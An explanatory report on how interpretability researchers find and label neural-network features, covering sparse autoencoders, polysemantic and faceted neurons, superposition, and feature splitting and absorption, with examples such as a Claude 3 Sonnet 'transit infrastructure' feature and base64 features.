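# How researchers interpret model features that span separate human categories

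## What a model feature is and why its scope is disputed

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a trained neural network by examining the numbers it computes between input and output. Much of the work consists of finding internal quantities that rise and fall with something recognisable in the input, and then naming them. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extracted millions of such quantities from Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet and named one of them "transit infrastructure". It is strongly active on text about trains, ferries, tunnels and bridges, and also on wormholes, the hypothetical shortcuts through spacetime. It is weakly active on mechanical instructions that specify which through-holes to use for which parts.

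This report uses the term "spanning feature" for a feature that responds to things humans place in different categories. One example is a feature that responds to ferries, tunnels and through-holes. People normally class a ferry as a vehicle, a tunnel as a piece of civil engineering, and a through-hole as a hole that goes all the way through a component.

The feature may represent one general notion that Sonnet has of a way across or through an obstacle, with all of these as instances. The extraction method may instead have combined several things that Sonnet handles separately, or the two-word name may be a poor description. Sonnet may also group things in a way that people have no ready category for. The way researchers find and name features doesn't rule out any of these explanations.

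### From activations to features

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, which its layers revise one after another. In some layers, each activation is the output of a single computing element called a neuron, but most neurons don't stand for just one thing. One common explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap.

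A direction is a fixed set of weights, one for each activation in the list. A list of *D* activations can be pictured as an arrow in *D*-dimensional space, and the direction gives a single number that measures how far the arrow extends that way. A neuron is the special case in which only one activation has a nonzero weight. A unit is any internal quantity that a researcher inspects, whether a neuron or a direction, and researchers call it a feature when they take it to represent something.

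Templeton and colleagues found their directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. They applied it halfway through Sonnet, to the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. The SAE has two halves. The encoder works out how active each feature is:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

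Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the list of *D* activations at one token, rescaled so that its squared length averages *D*. $\mathbf{e}_i$ is the list of learned weights belonging to feature *i*, the dot means "multiply entry by entry and add up", and $b_i$ is a learned offset. ReLU turns negative results into zero. If $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ comes out above zero, the feature is active, or "fires". The decoder then rebuilds the activations from whatever fired:

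$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = f_1(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_1 + f_2(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + f_F(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_F + \mathbf{c}$$

*F* is the number of features in the dictionary, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction that feature *i* contributes, $\mathbf{c}$ is a learned constant vector, and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts all the weights and offsets to make this loss small:

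$$\text{loss} = \text{average of } \Big( |\hat{\mathbf{x}} - \mathbf{x}|^2 + \lambda \big( f_1(\mathbf{x})\,|\mathbf{d}_1| + \dots + f_F(\mathbf{x})\,|\mathbf{d}_F| \big) \Big)$$

The average is over many tokens, and the vertical bars denote ordinary length. The left-hand term penalises bad reconstruction, while the right-hand term pushes most features to zero on any given token by penalising activity, with a weight $\lambda$ that the team set to 5. Multiplying by the length of the decoder direction prevents the SAE from reducing the penalty simply by shrinking its activations and lengthening its directions.

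The transit feature is number 3 in the smallest of three dictionaries, which has 1,048,576 entries. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in Sonnet's activations. The features also do not simply duplicate individual neurons. The team compared a random subset of features from the smallest dictionary with every neuron in the preceding layers, and for 82% of them, no neuron's activity had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature's activity.

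The SAE's training loss doesn't refer to human concepts. Training favours directions that help reconstruct activations while keeping the sparsity penalty low, so if tunnels and through-holes shift the activations in partly the same way, a single feature for both may reduce the penalty, whatever the reason for the overlap. Templeton and colleagues call reconstruction plus sparsity a proxy for what they want, and admit that it is unclear what the "ground truth" objective would be. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that an SAE is a separate model used in place of the original and may contain features that the original lacks.

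### How a feature gets its label

Training gives feature 3 a direction but no name. To label it, researchers run a large body of text through the model, rank the passages by how strongly they activate the feature, and write a short description of what the top ones share. Because there are millions of features, a second language model usually reads the passages and writes the label, not always accurately. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that the interpretation therefore depends on a set of examples and not on the vector. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) add in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* that such an automated label is not based on the feature's influence on the model's behaviour.

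Several labels fit the five printed examples for the transit feature, which were selected from its 20 most activating texts. The examples mention a bridge that every train line has to cross, the underwater tunnel between Oakland and San Francisco, the approaches to bridges and tunnels, an aqueduct on the way to Wrexham, and the Transbay Tube. "Transit infrastructure" fits all five, and so does the narrower "crossings". Two of the five use the phrase "choke point", so "bottlenecks on a route" is also plausible.

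Templeton and colleagues tested the label by having another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade roughly 1,000 of the feature's activations from 0 (the description is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (it cleanly identifies the text). The strong activations scored high. This test measures specificity, which is whether the label fits when the feature fires. A label that is too broad passes easily. If feature 3 tracked only crossings, for example, the grader would still find transit infrastructure in nearly every text that activated it. The team had more trouble measuring sensitivity, which is whether the feature fires whenever the label fits. They note that many features may represent something more specific than their visualisations show.

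Specificity also fell as activations weakened, and the through-holes appear in the weak range. Templeton and colleagues suggest several possible reasons. Sonnet might use activation strength to encode confidence, or the feature might fire fully on central examples and faintly on related ones. The SAE might separate features imperfectly, overlapping directions might interfere with each other, or the label might be slightly wrong in a way that shows up mainly at low strengths. If the feature fires faintly on related ideas, the through-holes are evidence that it concerns passage through things and that "transit" is too narrow, but if the cause is interference, they are noise and can't support a theory of what the feature represents. The team expects very weak activations to mean little, though it presents the through-holes as a case where some of the meaning survives.

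Steering, which means manually raising or lowering a feature's activation to see how the output changes, provides another kind of evidence. The team fixed the transit feature at five times its maximum and asked the model for the best way to get to the grocery store down the street. In the outputs that Ronge and colleagues quote, the normal answer is "1. Walk." and the steered one is "1. Walk across the bridge". The feature was inactive on this prompt before the intervention, so the bridge came from the steering. This is decent evidence that the feature does something related to its label, but it doesn't show which label is right, because a bridge is transit infrastructure, a crossing and often a bottleneck.

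### Competing definitions of "feature"

Some of the dispute over scope arises because the word "feature" is hard to define. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tried to define it and ended up with three working definitions, none of which fully satisfied them.

"Toy Models of Superposition" considers three definitions of a feature. The broadest counts any function of the input, but this makes "cat plus car" as much a feature as "cat", whereas the features researchers keep finding look like basic abstractions that form reliably across models. The second defines a feature as the presence of a human-understandable concept in the input. This would exclude features that people don't yet understand, such as an important chemical structure that AlphaFold, the protein-structure predictor, might pick out. The paper prefers the third definition, which counts any property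 of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Curve detectors in vision models qualify because they appear in model after model. The paper concedes that this definition is slightly circular and gives little help with features that researchers have only hypothesised or have only seen in superposition.

Only the definition based on human-understandable concepts requires a person to recognise the concept. Under that definition, the transit feature counts as a feature if someone can say what trains and wormholes have in common, but a real abstraction that is unfamiliar to people would be excluded. The permissive definition includes the transit feature, but it includes everything else too. Under the large-network definition, the transit feature counts if a larger model would give the whole grouping one neuron rather than split it up. That depends on the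 model, although in practice a person would have to identify the neuron.

Later work has not settled this. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, linear directions and circuit components (parts of a subnetwork that causally drives some behaviour) among the current meanings of "feature", and attributes the ambiguity to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. Barez and colleagues' account of features also varies within a couple of pages. They say that a concept need not have a natural human description, but then introduce features as representations of human-interpretable concepts. Their formal definition drops that restriction and describes a feature as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation predicts, and causally affects, the presence or expression of a concept.

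The philosophical distinction between a representation's vehicle and its content clears up some of the confusion. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes the vehicle as the internal item that carries information and the content as what the representation is about. "The transit feature" can refer to either. The dispute over scope is about the content, not the vehicle, which is a known list of numbers.

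### Three questions about a spanning feature

Asking what the transit feature represents runs together a question about the model, a question about the label and a question about people.

Feature 3 is one thing to the model only if the computation after it uses its activation in the same way whether the text concerns a ferry or a wormhole. Firing on both is not enough. Zhang and colleagues treat the set of inputs that activates a neuron as a concept in its own right, so a neuron that fires for tigers and cars is polysemantic (responsive to unrelated concepts) only relative to human vocabulary. This is a useful warning against trusting one's sense of what is odd, but by that standard every unit has its own concept, even "cat plus car", and no unit could fail. Ronge and colleagues adopt a stricter working test, which requires that the unit activate on instances of the concept and that manipulating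 it change the role the concept plays in the model's predictions. For feature 3, that would mean suppressing it in passages about ferries, tunnels and wormholes, and checking for a matching change in each. The grocery-store answer falls far short of this test. Williams and colleagues also doubt that a network has one correct decomposition into parts, in which case a unit might be a single thing at one level of detail and several at another.

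A feature can represent a single concept and still have a bad label. It can also be hard to tell whether the label is wrong or the feature mixes several concepts. Ronge and colleagues leave this question open for a feature they found in another model, Llama 3.1. Its label was about exposure to hazards or influential experiences, but it also fired on photographic exposure.

**Do humans already have the concept?** Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, describe machine concepts and human concepts as two spaces that only partly overlap, and they expect close inspection to reveal differences even within the overlap. But researchers can also have a concept and not think to look for it. Researchers studying a network trained on the board game Othello first looked for features meaning "black has a piece here" and "white has a piece here", but the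 network turned out to represent "the current player's piece" and "the other player's piece", which are concepts everybody has. The transit feature may be a similar case, since "a way across or through an obstacle" is easy enough to say once someone suggests it, although trains and ferries fit it less neatly than tunnels do.

The answers combine into verdicts as follows.

| One thing to the model? | Does the label state it? | Do humans have the concept? | Verdict |
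|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Shared abstraction |
| Yes | No | Yes | Shared abstraction, with an artifact of the label on top |
| Yes | At best roughly | No | Shared abstraction and ontology mismatch |
| No | No single concept to state | Does not arise | Artifact of the method that picked out the unit |

A shared abstraction is a single property that all the inputs a feature responds to have in common, and that the model uses in the same way for each. An artifact is an apparent grouping that comes from the extraction method or the label, not from the model. An ontology is the set of objects, properties and categories an agent uses to describe the world. An ontology mismatch occurs when a model's categories have no simple counterpart among human ones.

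A feature can show both shared abstraction and ontology mismatch, because shared abstraction depends on how the model uses the feature, while ontology mismatch depends on a comparison with people. For example, Hewitt and colleagues describe work in which researchers extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero that were new to human players but general enough to teach, and successfully taught them to four top grandmasters. The mismatch was smaller once the grandmasters had learned the concepts, although nothing inside AlphaZero had changed.

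## Units that mix unrelated concepts

A polysemantic unit responds to several concepts that have nothing relevant in common. It is the clearest case of a unit that does not represent a single concept for the model. The standard example is neuron 4e:55 of InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports that this neuron responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

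Neuron 4e:55 responds to both cats and cars, and Olah and colleagues use feature visualisation to argue that a visual resemblance between the two does not explain this. The method adjusts the pixels of an image to make a chosen neuron fire more, so anything that appears in the finished image is there because it raised the activation. For 4e:55, it produced a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. A neuron that detected two round shiny things side by side would fire on both eyes and headlights, but whiskers and legs would not make it fire more.

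Polysemantic neurons make a network hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. Polysemantic neurons are also easy to find. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) shows one in InceptionV1 that fires on dog noses and metal poles (and maybe boats). It also shows one in the language model GPT2-Medium that fires on commas in lists, on adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and on some prepositions.

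### Superposition step by step

The usual explanation is superposition. A network could use far more concepts than it has neurons, but with *n* neurons, only *n* directions can all be perpendicular to one another, so a network that kept its concepts entirely separate could store only *n* of them. If the directions may be slightly off perpendicular, the number that fit grows exponentially with *n*. The concepts then interfere with one another, so when one is present, the readings for others with overlapping directions also change.

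Sparsity keeps that cost low. Most concepts are absent from most inputs, so two overlapping concepts seldom turn up together.

For example, suppose a picture of a cat produces the activations (1, 1, 0) in three neurons, a picture of a car produces (1, 0, 1), and a picture of both produces the sum, (2, 1, 1).

| Picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Cat readout: n1 + n2 − n3 | Car readout: n1 − n2 + n3 |
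|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Car | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Cat and car | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Neuron 1 fires equally for cats and cars, so anyone who inspected it alone would call it polysemantic. But the next layer can still separate the two concepts by adding the activations of some neurons and subtracting those of others.

Strictly, this is not yet superposition, since two concepts fit easily into three dimensions. Adding a dog at (0, 1, 1) and a clock at (1, 1, 1) creates superposition, because there are now four concepts. The cat readout gives 0 for the dog but 1 for the clock, and that 1 is interference. A threshold removes it. Subtracting 1 from the cat readout and using a ReLU to turn negative results into zero gives 1 for a cat and 0 for each of the others. A clock detector can use n1 + n2 + n3 − 2 in the same way. These detectors give the right answers when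 the concepts appear one at a time. But a cat and a car together produce (2, 1, 1), and the clock detector then outputs 2, twice what it would give for a real clock. Whether the arrangement is useful depends on how often cats and cars appear in the same picture.

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to squeeze a list of feature values through fewer dimensions and then recover it, and the networks learned arrangements of this kind. For a version with no ReLU, the training loss behaves like this:

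$$L \sim \sum_i I_i\,(1 - |W_i|^2)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,(W_j \cdot W_i)^2$$

$W_i$ is the direction of feature *i*, and $I_i$ is its importance. The left-hand sum shrinks when the network represents a feature at full length, and the right-hand sum grows when directions overlap. Without a ReLU, the network never benefits from storing more features than it has dimensions. Adding a ReLU at the output can make this worthwhile because, on inputs with a single active feature, it cuts negative overlaps to zero, so they add no error. A negative offset does the same for small positive overlaps.

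The smallest case has two features and one dimension. The network can give one feature the direction +1 and the other −1. It can recover either feature when only one is active, but if both are fully active they cancel and it recovers neither. With five features of varying importance and two dimensions, the number of features the network stored depended on sparsity, or how often each feature was absent. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

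*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) explains why co-occurrence matters. When only one of two overlapping concepts is present, the network has to distinguish a strong reading from a weak one, which a threshold does easily. When both are present, it has to treat a medium reading and a strong reading as the same, which is much harder. If two independent concepts each appear with probability *p*, exactly one appears with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*) and both appear with probability *p*². Exactly one concept is therefore present only twice as often as both at *p* = 0.5, but about 200 times as often at *p* = 0.01. The harder case never arises for mutually exclusive concepts, because they are never present together.

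There is evidence of this in networks other than toy models. Olah and colleagues traced a neuron in InceptionV1 that detects cars from windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no neuron dedicated to cars, and the weights spread the car information over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. The network had already separated cars from other things before mixing them with dogs, so the mixing can't be due to difficulty telling the two apart.

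Gurnee and colleagues found something similar in Pythia, a family of language models, by looking for neurons that respond to two-word phrases such as "social security" but not to either word without the other. They found many, but nearly all of them also fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly than on the target. Even so, the summed activation of three such neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens they observed. Two-word phrases are suited to sharing neurons in this way because only one can end at any given token.

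### Polysemanticity from other causes

Observing that a single neuron is polysemantic doesn't establish superposition, which is the claim that a whole layer holds more features than it has dimensions. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), a theoretical study of how networks divide their dimensions among features, treats superposition as one of several forms of polysemanticity.

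A network may have enough neurons to give each feature its own and still not align its features with individual neurons, as in the cat and car example with only two concepts. Gurnee and colleagues point out that this is expected in the residual stream, since nothing in the architecture favours the coordinate axes over other directions. It is more surprising in layers that apply a ReLU or similar function to each neuron separately, because features that share a neuron there interfere with each other.

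Training can also mix concepts by accident. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arose from noise, or from a penalty that pushes activations towards zero. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) cites the same work on random starting weights, which can align a neuron with several concepts even when there are enough neurons to represent each one separately.

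Some computations work by mixing their inputs. For example, a network can multiply two numbers *x* and *y* by taking a quarter of (*x* + *y*)² and subtracting a quarter of (*x* − *y*)². A neuron that tracks *x* + *y* will fire when *x* is large and also when *y* is large. A researcher who varied one number at a time would list two separate triggers, although the neuron tracks a single quantity that the calculation uses.

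Spelling is a more mundane cause in language models. A neuron that fires on both river banks and lenders may be responding to the word "bank" before later layers distinguish its meanings. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) tested this with pairs of sentences that shared either a word but not a meaning, or a meaning but not a word. Across nine models of 110 million to 70 billion parameters and 407 ambiguous words, sharing a word produced more similar neuron activations than sharing a meaning. In the largest model, Llama 2 70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for a shared word and 0.076 for a shared meaning. In GPT-2, the difference shrank in later layers but never disappeared. The inputs that activate such a neuron have a spelling in common, so it looks polysemantic only to someone who expects them to share a meaning.

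### Faceted neurons

A neuron can respond to several distinct things without mixing unrelated concepts. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron "faceted" if its various triggers share a meaning, such as a cutlery neuron that fires on knives, forks and spoons. They contrast this with a polysemantic neuron that fires on dice and poetry. Olah and colleagues show how a faceted neuron can form. InceptionV1 detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads along two separate pathways that inhibit each other, then joins them in a neuron that responds to a dog's head facing either way.

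A common check for polysemanticity is to collect the inputs that strongly activate a neuron and see whether they form clusters. The clusters might be knives, forks and spoons, or dice and poetry. Someone then has to decide whether the clusters belong together, and Gurnee and colleagues admit that this is "currently a subjective definition". They leave a formal definition to future work.

The definition in the survey by Barez and colleagues adds a causal condition. A neuron is polysemantic if it is strongly active for two distinct concepts and intervening on it changes the behaviour connected with both. This excludes neurons that fire without affecting behaviour. It doesn't exclude the cutlery neuron, because knives and forks are distinct concepts.

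A count of polysemantic neurons can include neurons that don't mix unrelated concepts. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* counts a GPT-2 neuron as polysemantic if it is among the most active 30% for more than one class of text. It finds that in IMDB, a collection of film reviews classed as favourable or unfavourable, over 60% of the most active neurons are common to both classes. A neuron that responds to film reviews in general would be among them, though hardly anyone would say that it mixes unrelated concepts.

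### Attempts to count and score polysemantic units

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, made a careful early count of neurons that mix unrelated concepts. They studied the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes, and described each neuron with a logical formula instead of a one-word label. Their program combined human-annotated image regions, such as "water" or "river", using AND, OR and NOT, and kept the formulas that best matched the regions where the neuron was most active. It scored each match by intersection over union, the area where the neuron fires and the formula holds divided by the area where either is true.

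Longer formulas fit better, raising the average score from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts. One neuron's single-concept label was "bullring", while its longer formula listed pitches, tennis courts and baseball fields and excluded football fields. Even 0.099 is a loose fit, so such a formula is only a clue to what a neuron does.

Mu and Andreas then inspected 128 randomly chosen neurons by hand. They judged 88 of them (69%) to have learned some meaningful combination of concepts and the other 31% to be polysemantic. The 88 meaningful neurons break down as follows:

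| What the neuron detects | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An abstraction whose component words are related | 50 | Towers, or bathrooms |
| A visual abstraction whose component words look unrelated | 28 | Cradle OR autobus OR fire escape, which are all things with vertical rails |
| A narrower version of an annotated concept | 10 | (Water OR river) AND NOT blue |

The 28 neurons in the middle row matter most for interpreting features that span categories. A reader who saw only the words "cradle, autobus, fire escape" would call that neuron polysemantic, and the annotators had no category for vertical rails. If Mu and Andreas had judged by words alone, they would have called 68 of the 128 neurons polysemantic (53%) instead of 40 (31%). The result therefore depends heavily on how hard the judge looks for a common property. Some of the remaining 40 may well have common properties that nobody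 noticed.

The share of units judged polysemantic also depends on which activations the judge looks at. Mu and Andreas used only the strongest 0.5%. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) repeated the inspection on 128 random units across all activation strengths and found about 85% of them polysemantic. The other 15% or so fired for related concepts at every strength. Many of the formulas for weaker activations were like "black or blue or grey", which suggests that the neuron wasn't recognising anything in particular at those strengths. The 85% figure therefore probably overestimates the share of neurons that combine several definite concepts.

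Later researchers tried to automate the judgement. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) compared an automated measure with the judgements of people, who looked at example images and chose whether the images showed one concept, two, or three or more. This kind of check can show that a measure agrees with human perception, but not that human perception describes the network correctly.

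The most elaborate of these scores is the Polysemanticity Index, which Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, applied to the image classifier ResNet-50. For each neuron they took the 50 image patches that activated it most and passed them through CLIP, a model that places images and text in one shared space. They then sorted the patches into between two and five clusters and computed three scores:

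- *S* measures how cleanly the patches separate into clusters.
- *Q* measures how well the clusters match the class labels of the source images.
- *D* measures how clearly each cluster has a name, as the gap between the best-matching text description and the runner-up.

Each score could be above zero by luck. To correct for that, Gupta and Kumar recomputed it 20 times on randomised data and expressed the real score as a number of standard deviations above the random average. A sigmoid function squashes the result to between 0 and 1, with 0.5 meaning chance. The index is the product of the three calibrated scores:

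$$\text{PSI} = \hat{S} \cdot \hat{Q} \cdot \hat{D}$$

A neuron at chance on all three therefore scores 0.125. Neurons in the network's last block scored higher than those in the previous block. One high-scoring neuron split roughly 54 to 46 between column-like structures and foliage, while a lower-scoring one fired consistently on dog faces. Gupta and Kumar measured how well the index separates real neurons from randomised ones using the AUROC, on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their table gives 0.987 for the last block, but their text gives 0.599 for the same quantity.

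The calibration of *S* has a worse problem. Gupta and Kumar make its randomised data by rotating the whole CLIP space of the original patches. As they note, rotation leaves every distance between patches unchanged. The clusters therefore stay the same too, and a neuron's real score should equal its random average. Yet they report a perfect AUROC of 1.000 for *S* alone, which the procedure they describe can't have produced.

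They also pasted new patches over the strongest patch for ten high-scoring neurons. A patch from the same cluster raised the activation by 0.15 on average, while a patch from the neuron's other cluster lowered it. The drop is odd because the neuron supposedly responds to both clusters, and both patches were among its top 50. It may mean that the surrounding image also matters.

Even a flawless version of the index would not distinguish a polysemantic neuron from a faceted one. A cutlery neuron, for example, could score very well because knives, forks and spoons would form neat clusters with clear names and different class labels. The *D* score also depends on the text model that supplies the names. When Gupta and Kumar used a different text model, the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of only 0.21.

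### Polysemantic features that survive sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are meant to undo superposition, don't remove all polysemanticity. Ait Hou and Hwa found that 18% to 36% of active SAE features in GPT-2 and Pythia-410M, depending on the layer, responded about equally to two senses of an ambiguous word. A dictionary four times as large gave nearly the same result for GPT-2.

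However, their measure can also flag features that don't mix unrelated concepts. A feature for nouns, for example, would respond equally to both senses of "bank". Their main example is a GPT-2 feature that doesn't distinguish between the senses of 232 different words, including "foot", "church" and "dance", and is active on 47.5% of all inputs. They conclude that it encodes word form, but a feature that fires on 232 words can't be detecting the form of any one of them, and a feature active on nearly half of all inputs could be tracking almost any very general property.

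An SAE can also introduce its own mixtures. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that polysemanticity in SAE features comes from concepts that are often present together, whether or not they are correlated. For example, two independent concepts that each appear 90% of the time will appear together 81% of the time. This is the reverse of superposition in the network itself, where overlapping concepts interfere least when they rarely occur together.

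*Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, AAAI 2026) proposes that some surviving polysemantic features serve a function. On this view, a network uses the same activations to store which concepts are present and how they combine. A neuron that responds to "late" and to "party" might be computing something about the pair, such as "fashionable".

To test this, Claflin trained an SAE with 50,000 features on a middle layer of the language model OpenLLaMA-3B, together with an extra component that predicts the SAE's errors from its features. This component combines the features both linearly and by multiplying them in pairs. Training the two together cut the reconstruction error by 41.3% compared with an ordinary SAE. It also roughly halved the distortion in the model's next-token predictions when the reconstruction replaced the real activations.

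These large improvements are only indirect evidence about polysemanticity, because both measure how well the system reproduces the model, not how many features respond to unrelated concepts. Nearly all of the gain in predictions came from the linear part, which reduced the distortion by 50.9% on its own, compared with 51.9% for the two parts together. The part that could represent an interaction between "late" and "party" added about one percentage point.

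Claflin also raised and lowered the activation of a single "integration" feature and found that its effect on word choice depended jointly on formality and emotion (*p* = 0.027). Of 7,500 candidates, this feature responded most strongly to the experimental conditions, but its meaning remained unclear. The strongest activations of such features were mostly on the word "that" and closing brackets. The hypothesis is reasonable, and the multiplication example shows that a mixture can be what a computation needs, but this experiment supports the hypothesis only weakly.

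### Unrelated to whom?

All these counts and scores depend at some point on a person, or a model trained on human descriptions, classifying two things as unrelated. One objection, already implicit in Zhang and colleagues' account of concepts, is that "unrelated" only ever means unrelated to humans. The vertical-rails neuron is some evidence for this objection.

The best reply is that researchers can measure how the network later uses the two concepts without deciding whether they are related. In the three-neuron example, the cat readout is 2 for a cat and 0 for a car. Black and colleagues describe how a real network could also separate concepts this way. If one neuron fires on cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and another fires on dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels, the two firing together can push a later car neuron over its threshold while every other later neuron stays below its own.

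Ait Hou and Hwa ran a measurement of this kind on GPT-2, replacing the activations of chosen neurons with their averages and recording how much worse the model became at predicting text. They did this for 53 ambiguous words. Here a positive number means worse prediction:

| Neurons removed | Effect on sentences with sense A | Effect on sentences with sense B |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for sense A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
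| Selective for sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Indifferent to sense | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

The result for sense B is clear, but the result for sense A is less so because removing random neurons changed the predictions by a similar amount in the other direction. A separate test gives more convincing evidence. A simple classifier could identify the sense from the selective neurons 91.1% of the time, but from the indifferent neurons only 41.9% of the time, which is no better than guessing. So the network separates the two senses in particular neurons.

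This experiment still relies on human categories, since the two senses came from a dictionary. But the dictionary only determined which senses to compare, and the network could have failed to separate them. A negative result would be harder to interpret. Gurnee and colleagues imagine a layer of 100 neurons that each represent one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. The residual stream could carry the information about which kind of text is present outside those neurons, and a researcher who examined only the 100 neurons might wrongly conclude that the network fails to distinguish the two.

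Separation in later layers is also not enough to show that a neuron is polysemantic. A competent language model has to distinguish knives from forks, so its later layers will separate those too, and by this standard the cutlery neuron would be polysemantic. If the cutlery neuron differs from the cat and car neuron, it is because some later computation also uses its activation in the same way for all three utensils, perhaps to recognise a laid table. The same question applies to the vertical-rails neuron. Mu and Andreas could see the rails in the pictures, but the pictures alone can't show whether the rest of the network processes rails on a cradle and rails on a fire escape in the same way.

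## How the decomposition method sets a feature's scope

A neuron that responds to both cradles and fire escapes is part of the network, so its breadth is a property of the network. The breadth of an SAE feature also depends on how many features researchers choose to give the SAE and how strongly they make training favour sparsity. For example, a larger dictionary than the one that produced the transit feature might have had separate features for tunnels and ferries, even with no change to Sonnet.

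### The base64 features

The best-known example comes from a small one-layer language model. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) trained SAEs of several sizes on the model's 512 neurons. An SAE with 512 features had one feature for base64, a scheme that encodes computer data as strings of letters, digits and a couple of symbols. That feature seemed to fire on every token of such strings. An SAE with 4,096 features had three base64 features, which together covered about the same tokens, and one with 16,384 had many more. This pattern, in which a broad feature in a small SAE becomes several narrow ones in a larger SAE, is called feature splitting.

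At first the three features looked like duplicates, since they all fired on base64 and all made similar tokens more likely to come next. The team then found that one fired more on letters and another more on digits. These two had nearly the same effect on the model's predictions, except that the digit feature raised the probability of another digit much less. This is probably because the tokenizer merges neighbouring digits into one token, so a single-digit token is not followed by another digit. Distinguishing letters from digits therefore helps the model predict the next token even when the string is random.

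The third feature followed no obvious rule, but its response to "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces, gave the team a clue. When they decoded the strings that most activated each of the three features, only the third feature's strings contained readable text. The feature was tracking whether the encoded data was ordinary text, a distinction the team had not thought to look for.

Someone with only the 512-feature dictionary would have reported a single base64 concept and missed all this. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an ideal set of "true features" that an unlimited dictionary would return, and that smaller dictionaries summarise it coarsely. But they also noticed that some features in the larger dictionaries combined parts of several features from the smaller ones, rather than simply branching from one. This fits poorly with the idea that each broad feature summarises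 its own set of narrow ones.

### How sparsity splits and absorbs features

To see why this happens, suppose a model represents a small hierarchy with three arrows, "animal", "dog" and "cat", each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. It represents a passage about a dog by adding "animal" and "dog", and a passage about a cat by adding "animal" and "cat".

If the SAE has only one feature for these passages, the best direction is the average of the two sums. That feature fires equally on dogs and cats, so people would label it "animal", but the reconstruction loses the difference between them. With two features, the SAE can point one along "animal plus dog" and the other along "animal plus cat", and reconstruct each passage exactly with only one feature active. The animal feature has then split in two, although the model still has its "animal" arrow.

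If the SAE has three features and some passages mention an animal without saying which kind, the SAE could match the model exactly with separate features for animal, dog and cat. But the sparsity penalty grows with the total length of the active features' contributions, so it is lower when a single feature represents animal and dog together. That feature's contribution has length √2 (about 1.41), while separate animal and dog contributions, each of length 1 and at right angles, have a total length of 2.

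| Passage | Arrows in the model | Penalty with separate animal, dog and cat features | Penalty if the dog and cat features include "animal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dog | Animal + dog | 2 | 1.41 |
| A cat | Animal + cat | 2 | 1.41 |
| An unspecified animal | Animal | 1 | 1 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct everything perfectly, so training favours the one with the lower sparsity penalty, in which the "animal" feature doesn't activate on dogs and cats. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this "feature absorption" in *A is for Absorption*, because the specific features have absorbed the general one. Training an SAE that limits the number of active features, instead of penalising their strength, similarly favours absorption, which uses one feature where the matching dictionary uses two.

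Chanin and colleagues found a clear case of absorption in the language model Gemma-2-2B. One SAE feature fired on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", where a separate feature for that word fired instead. The "short" feature's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular), about a fifth of the main S feature's similarity. But the "short" feature fired about five times as strongly, so it supplied a similar amount of "starts with S". When the team prompted Gemma for the word's first letter, removing this feature affected the answer far more than removing any other. After they took out its "starts with S" component, removing the rest of the feature had no significant effect. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones.

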